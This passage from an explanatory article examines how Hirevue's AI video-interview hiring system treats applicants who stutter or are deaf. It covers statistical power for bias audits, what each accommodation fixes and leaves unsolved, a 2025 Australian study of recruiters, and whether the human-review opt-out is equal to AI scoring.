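An employer with 1,000 applicants would have about ten who stutter. On average 2.4 of them would pass instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Hirevue's bias checks include Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples because it calculates probabilities exactly, but ten people are still too few to detect this gap. A larger gap is easier to detect. If the pass rates were 30% and 15%, the same formula gives a requirement of about 45 applicants who stutter, or 4,500 in total.

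A large vendor has enough applicants to test for bias against people who stutter, but it doesn't know which applicants stutter. Hirevue uses more than 900,000 applicant records for its bias checks, so if 1% of those applicants stutter, the records include more than 9,000 people who do. After launch, Hirevue relies on employers for demographic data, and for some projects it runs yearly analyses only if the contract includes them.

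A much smaller study could measure the effect of transcription errors. A vendor could recruit people who stutter or are deaf and score each interview twice, once from the software's transcript and once from an accurate one. Because each person would serve as their own comparison, about 35 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an average drop in score half as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes.

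### What each accommodation can fix

Employers generally have to accommodate an applicant's known disability, but an accommodation that solves one problem can leave another untouched.

| Change | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions for the questions | The applicant can't hear the question or gets inaccurate captions | Software or a reviewer misjudges the applicant's own speech |
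| Corrected transcript of the answers | Wrong, missing or invented words | The product also scores sound |
| Written answers | Mishearing and scoring of sound | The applicant finds writing in English difficult, or the scores aren't comparable with those for speech |
| Extra time | Blocks and slow speech | Transcription errors, or a low fluency score |
| Human review | Errors in the software's score | The reviewer dislikes or misunderstands the voice |

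Captions for recorded questions should be the easiest of these to provide, because an employer can write them once and show them to everyone. Hirevue's *Accessibility Statement* (2020, last updated in September 2022) recommended that employers do this, since the company's platform had no captioning of its own. It also mentioned Google Chrome's automatic captions, which D.K. later had to use and found inaccurate. In a live AI interview, the software has the text of each question before it speaks, so it could display that text.

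Hirevue argues in its 2025 statement that human transcription is too slow and expensive for millions of answers. Although this is a good reason not to transcribe every interview by hand, it is a weaker reason to refuse human transcripts to the few applicants who need them. A million interviews of typical length contain about 146,000 hours of answers. If one applicant in a hundred needed a human transcript, about 1,500 hours would have to be transcribed by hand. Applicants could also correct their own transcripts, and the employer could check any disputed passage against the recording.

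Extra time can matter even for people with a moderate stutter. At the average reading speeds in Yawatkar and colleagues' study, a fluent speaker says 326 words in two minutes. A person who stutters would need about two minutes and 33 seconds to say the same number, and some people would need far longer.

### Do applicants know they can ask?

*Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) examines how Australian employers use AI hiring systems. Between March 2022 and March 2023, Sheard interviewed 23 people: 18 recruiters, two careers coaches, an AI expert and two employees of an AI developer. Thirteen of the recruiters had used such systems, and five had used video interviewing. Sheard also analysed public documents from Hirevue and the Australian vendor Sapia.

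Every recruiter who had used these systems said disabled applicants could ask for adjustments, but participants said applicants rarely did. Some applicants may not trust the employer, or may want to show they can manage without help. Others don't know they need an adjustment. A careers coach for disabled people explained that employers ask about adjustments on the application form without describing the later stages, so applicants "don't know what's coming".

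Someone who stutters can't sensibly decide whether to ask for more time without knowing the time limit. One participant, a recruiter, allowed 30 seconds for warm-up questions and two minutes for questions about past behaviour. Another, who coaches applicants, said that employers often don't announce the limits and that the software had cut clients off halfway through their answers.

Recruiters may not know much about the software either. Two asked their vendors whether it disadvantaged people with accents. The vendors said it did not, but gave no evidence.

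Some applicants leave instead of asking for help. Sheard cites a recruiter who reported that 90% of applicants from non-English-speaking backgrounds dropped out at the video interview, and who has stopped using that format. Sheard gives no drop-out rate for other applicants, so we can't tell how much accent or language contributed. But an audit that compares only the scores of people who finished would miss anyone who left because of the format.

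Sheard found participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, so the results can't show how common these problems are. The study also relies mainly on recruiters, who know how many applicants asked for an adjustment but not how many needed one. It's still evidence that an employer can have an adjustments policy that hardly anyone uses.

### Is the alternative route equal?

Hirevue's 2025 statement gives the example of an applicant who needs extra time "due to a qualified disability" and clicks a button marked "Request Accommodations". By clicking, the applicant discloses to the employer that they have a disability, though not which one. The employer handles the request and decides whether to grant an exemption.

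In the same example, the button also removes the games from the assessment, because they have strict time limits. Elsewhere in the statement, Hirevue describes the games as a safeguard for strong applicants whose interview answers are unusual, since an employer could follow up with someone who did well on the games but badly in the interview. An applicant who stutters might do very well on a number game that requires no speech, but would lose the chance to play it by asking for more time to speak.

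Hirevue asks applicants for consent to AI scoring before the assessment, and anyone can refuse without mentioning a disability. Applicants who refuse record the same interview, and a recruiter rates it on the scale the software uses. This avoids scores based on a bad transcript, but the recruiter hears the applicant's voice. Someone with a strong accent that the software transcribes well might be better off with the software, while a deaf applicant with a garbled transcript would probably do better with a person. Both need to know how accurate their transcript is to make an informed choice.

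The two routes may also differ in practice. Two or three trained raters marked each answer in Hirevue's training data, while an employer might assign one busy recruiter to the applicants who opt out. Recruiters may look first at people who already have scores. Hirevue says opting out doesn't exclude anyone from the hiring process, but its statement doesn't compare how often applicants on each route advance. Its guide describes the opt-out for AI-scored assessments but doesn't explain how the opt-out would apply to the English grade in AI Interviewer.

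Employers can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the more generous settings. Hirevue recommends unlimited retries and unrestricted preparation time for all applicants, and someone who stutters can use both without giving a reason. But each employer can restrict either one.
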